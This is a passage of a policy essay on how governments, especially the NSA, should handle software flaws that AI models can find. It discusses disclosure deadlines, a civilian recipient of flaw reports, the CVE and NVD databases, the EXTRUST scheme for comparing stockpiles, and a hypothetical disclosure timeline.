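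Another proposal is for governments, software vendors, infrastructure operators and emergency response organisations to coordinate disclosure, both nationally and internationally. It comes from an article whose summary Schneier (2026) posted in June in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*. The article also notes that both the United States and China now have AI that can find vulnerabilities.

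The agencies can reply that disclosure endangers customers who are slow to install the patch, because AI can quickly turn a patch into an exploit. This is a better argument than their familiar complaint about unilateral disarmament. Suppose disclosure exposes a tenth of the firewall's customers to an almost certain attack, because they have not installed the patch by the time attackers have an exploit. If the NSA instead keeps the flaw secret for a year, with a 5 percent chance of losing it and exposing every customer, the expected exposure is 5 percent, half as much. With these invented figures, and the same risk each year, secrecy is safer for about two years.

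An automatic deadline could also expose past operations. Once the foreign ministry knows about the flaw, it can search its old logs for anyone who used it. It might find the NSA's malware, work out which files the agency copied, and help other governments recognise the same tools. Case-by-case review gives the agency time to remove its malware first, which could save the life of a human source who had helped with the break-in.

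Some flaws endanger almost no Americans, such as a hole in a radio that only one foreign army uses. Reporting it would only help that army fix its equipment, and foreign governments would not necessarily report similar flaws in return. China's two-day reporting rule, for example, includes no promise that the state will stop using the flaws it receives.

The argument about slow patching is the weakest of these, because secrecy mostly postpones the danger. When the NSA eventually loses or reports the firewall flaw, the tenth of customers who patch slowly will still be exposed, and all customers will have been at risk in the meantime. Waiting helps only if the firewall goes out of use before the flaw becomes known, or if customers start patching faster. The points about past operations and foreign military equipment are much stronger. They justify a short delay for an agency to withdraw and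 an exemption for products that Americans do not use, but not keeping flaws in ordinary firewalls secret for years.

An AI-found flaw would also be hard to define. An analyst might get a hint from a model and do the rest by hand, or an agency might use a classified model that nobody else has. A rule based on how widely Americans use the affected product would be harder to evade than one based on how the analyst found the flaw.

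### A civilian recipient and a divided NSA

Another way to keep unpatched flaws from spies is to send reports to a civilian body that does no hacking of its own. Gold Eagle already does this in part by using CISA's platform. But reports to China's civilian ministry can still reach a spy agency, so the American body would also need a rule against passing unpatched flaws to intelligence staff.

Under such a rule, civilian officials could not discuss a report with the NSA, which may know from its spying that a foreign service is already using the flaw. They might therefore give that flaw low priority. The NSA could still send the civilian body a list of the products under attack without seeing the reports.

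A more drastic reform would separate the NSA's two missions, attacking foreign systems and defending American ones. According to OODA Loop's *Vulnerabilities, the Search for Buried Treasure, and the US Government*, these missions conflicted less during the Cold War because adversaries such as the Soviet Union used their own communications technology, so the Americans could attack one system and defend another. Now both sides often use the same firewalls and operating systems. Before the first VEP charter, the NSA's director alone decided what to do with each flaw the agency found.

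In December 2013, a review group that President Obama had appointed after the Snowden leaks recommended moving the NSA's defensive directorate into a separate agency within the Defense Department. The NSA instead merged its offensive and defensive directorates in 2016, though it created a new cybersecurity directorate in 2019. Separation is workable, since Germany and France both have national cybersecurity agencies outside their foreign intelligence services.

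However, defenders learn from colleagues who break into systems for a living, and separating the two groups would make that harder. The combined agency also sometimes chooses defence. In January 2020, for example, the NSA publicly took credit for reporting a serious flaw in how Windows checked digital certificates. If the defenders moved out, the hackers might stop telling them about new flaws, and fewer people inside the agency would be left to argue for disclosure. The case for separation is stronger for AI testing, where staff with no hacking mission could examine an unreleased model and report the flaws it found.

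### Rebuilding the flaw database

Once a maker discloses a flaw, defenders need to know which products have it and how urgent it is. The CVE Program, which the non-profit MITRE manages and CISA oversees, gives each publicly known flaw an identifying number. NIST's National Vulnerability Database then adds details such as severity. Both are struggling to keep up. Elizabeth Eigner of Microsoft told the DEF CON hacking conference that flaws were arriving "at an AI pace" while people still processed them "at a human scale", Cybersecurity Dive reported.

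In April, NIST announced that it would add details only for important flaws in its National Vulnerability Database (Cimpanu, 2026, *NIST gives up enriching most CVEs*). In August, it asked for ideas on modernising the database. In response, *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, by Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, proposes four structural changes meant to rebuild the whole system around CVE.

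The security company Rapid7 wants more money for both databases, an updated VEP, and records that better reflect what AI can do. One widely used score estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw, but it relies on attackers' past behavior. Rapid7 would also record whether an AI model had demonstrated a working exploit and whether a flaw was dangerous in combination with others. Without this information, a hospital might ignore two modest flaws in its firewall that together let an intruder take control.

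Attackers can read the same records, and a note that two flaws combine well would save them work. The databases also contain nothing about a flaw an agency is still keeping secret. Better records would mainly reduce harm after a flaw is disclosed, which is when most of EternalBlue's victims were hit.

### Comparing secret stockpiles

Rival governments probably hold some of the same secret flaws without knowing it. *EXTRUST* (Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way for them to find out which flaws they share without showing each other their stockpiles. The proposal assumes that governments know a secret flaw also endangers their own computers, and that they are more willing to disclose a flaw if another state has it too.

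Each state first describes its flaws in a standard form, giving the product, the type of mistake and the faulty function. Two states that have found the firewall flaw should then produce the same description. Publishing hashes of the descriptions to find matches would be unsafe, because a rival could work out which descriptions had been hashed. If there are 1,000 types of mistake and the firewall has 50,000 functions, only 50 million descriptions are possible. A computer could hash them all in about a minute and compare the results with the published hashes.

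EXTRUST uses multi-party computation, a cryptographic technique that lets several computers calculate a result together without revealing their inputs. A state learns when another participant has submitted the same flaw, but the rest of each stockpile stays secret. The design assumes that all other participants may cheat. It also avoids special security chips, because a government would have to trust the country that made them.

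AI could make such a system more useful. If two rival agencies searched with the same model, and their findings overlapped as much as those of the agency and the software maker in the earlier invented example, each would learn that two thirds of the flaws in its stockpile were also in the other's.

The descriptions are a practical weakness because, as Reinhold and colleagues acknowledge, two different flaws could get the same description, and two states could describe one flaw differently. A bigger difficulty is that a match doesn't force any state to disclose the flaw. A state could use AI to find a new flaw, submit it, and learn from a match that a rival had it too. It could then quietly protect its own networks and watch for the rival's hackers. Governments that expected this would not submit their most valuable flaws.

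### One flaw under three sets of rules

Suppose that on day 0 a developer's unreleased model finds the flaw in the login page, which the NSA has been using for years. The developer needs five days to confirm the flaw, and the maker needs 30 days to patch it. On day 10, government testers examine the model and find the flaw too. The table compares the present system with two reforms. Under automatic disclosure, the NSA has a week to report what it finds with the model. Under the civilian reform, civilian staff receive the reports and test the model. They tell the maker at once and may not tell the NSA until the patch is out.

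| | Present system | Automatic disclosure | Civilian recipient and tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| **If the developer tells the maker** | | | |
| Maker learns of the flaw | Day 5 | Day 5 | Day 5 |
| NSA learns that the model can find it | Day 10 | Day 10 | Day 35 or later |
| Patch comes out | Day 35 | Day 35 | Day 35 |
| **If the developer tells nobody** | | | |
| Maker learns of the flaw | No set date | Day 17 | Day 10 |
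| NSA learns that the model can find it | Day 10 | Day 10 | Day 40 or later |
| Patch comes out | No set date | Day 47 | Day 40 |

If the developer reports the flaw, neither reform gets it patched sooner. The civilian reform only removes the advance warning that now gives the NSA 25 days to copy files or find another way in. The reforms speed up repair when the developer does not report the flaw, perhaps because its policy does not cover commercial products it has no permission to test. Under the present system, the NSA could then keep using the flaw until its board voted to disclose it or someone else found it.

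Thirty days would be quick for many makers today, but they will increasingly have to work that fast. Project Zero, Google's team for finding zero-days, will cut its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028, according to *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026).

In all of these cases, the developer learns that the NSA already had the flaw only if the agency asks it to wait. Such a request can now be entirely private. A law could let the agency ask for a delay of up to two weeks if it gave its reasons to an independent inspector, who would later publish the number of requests. The NSA would have time to leave the ministry's network safely, but the firewall's other customers would get their patch up to two weeks late.
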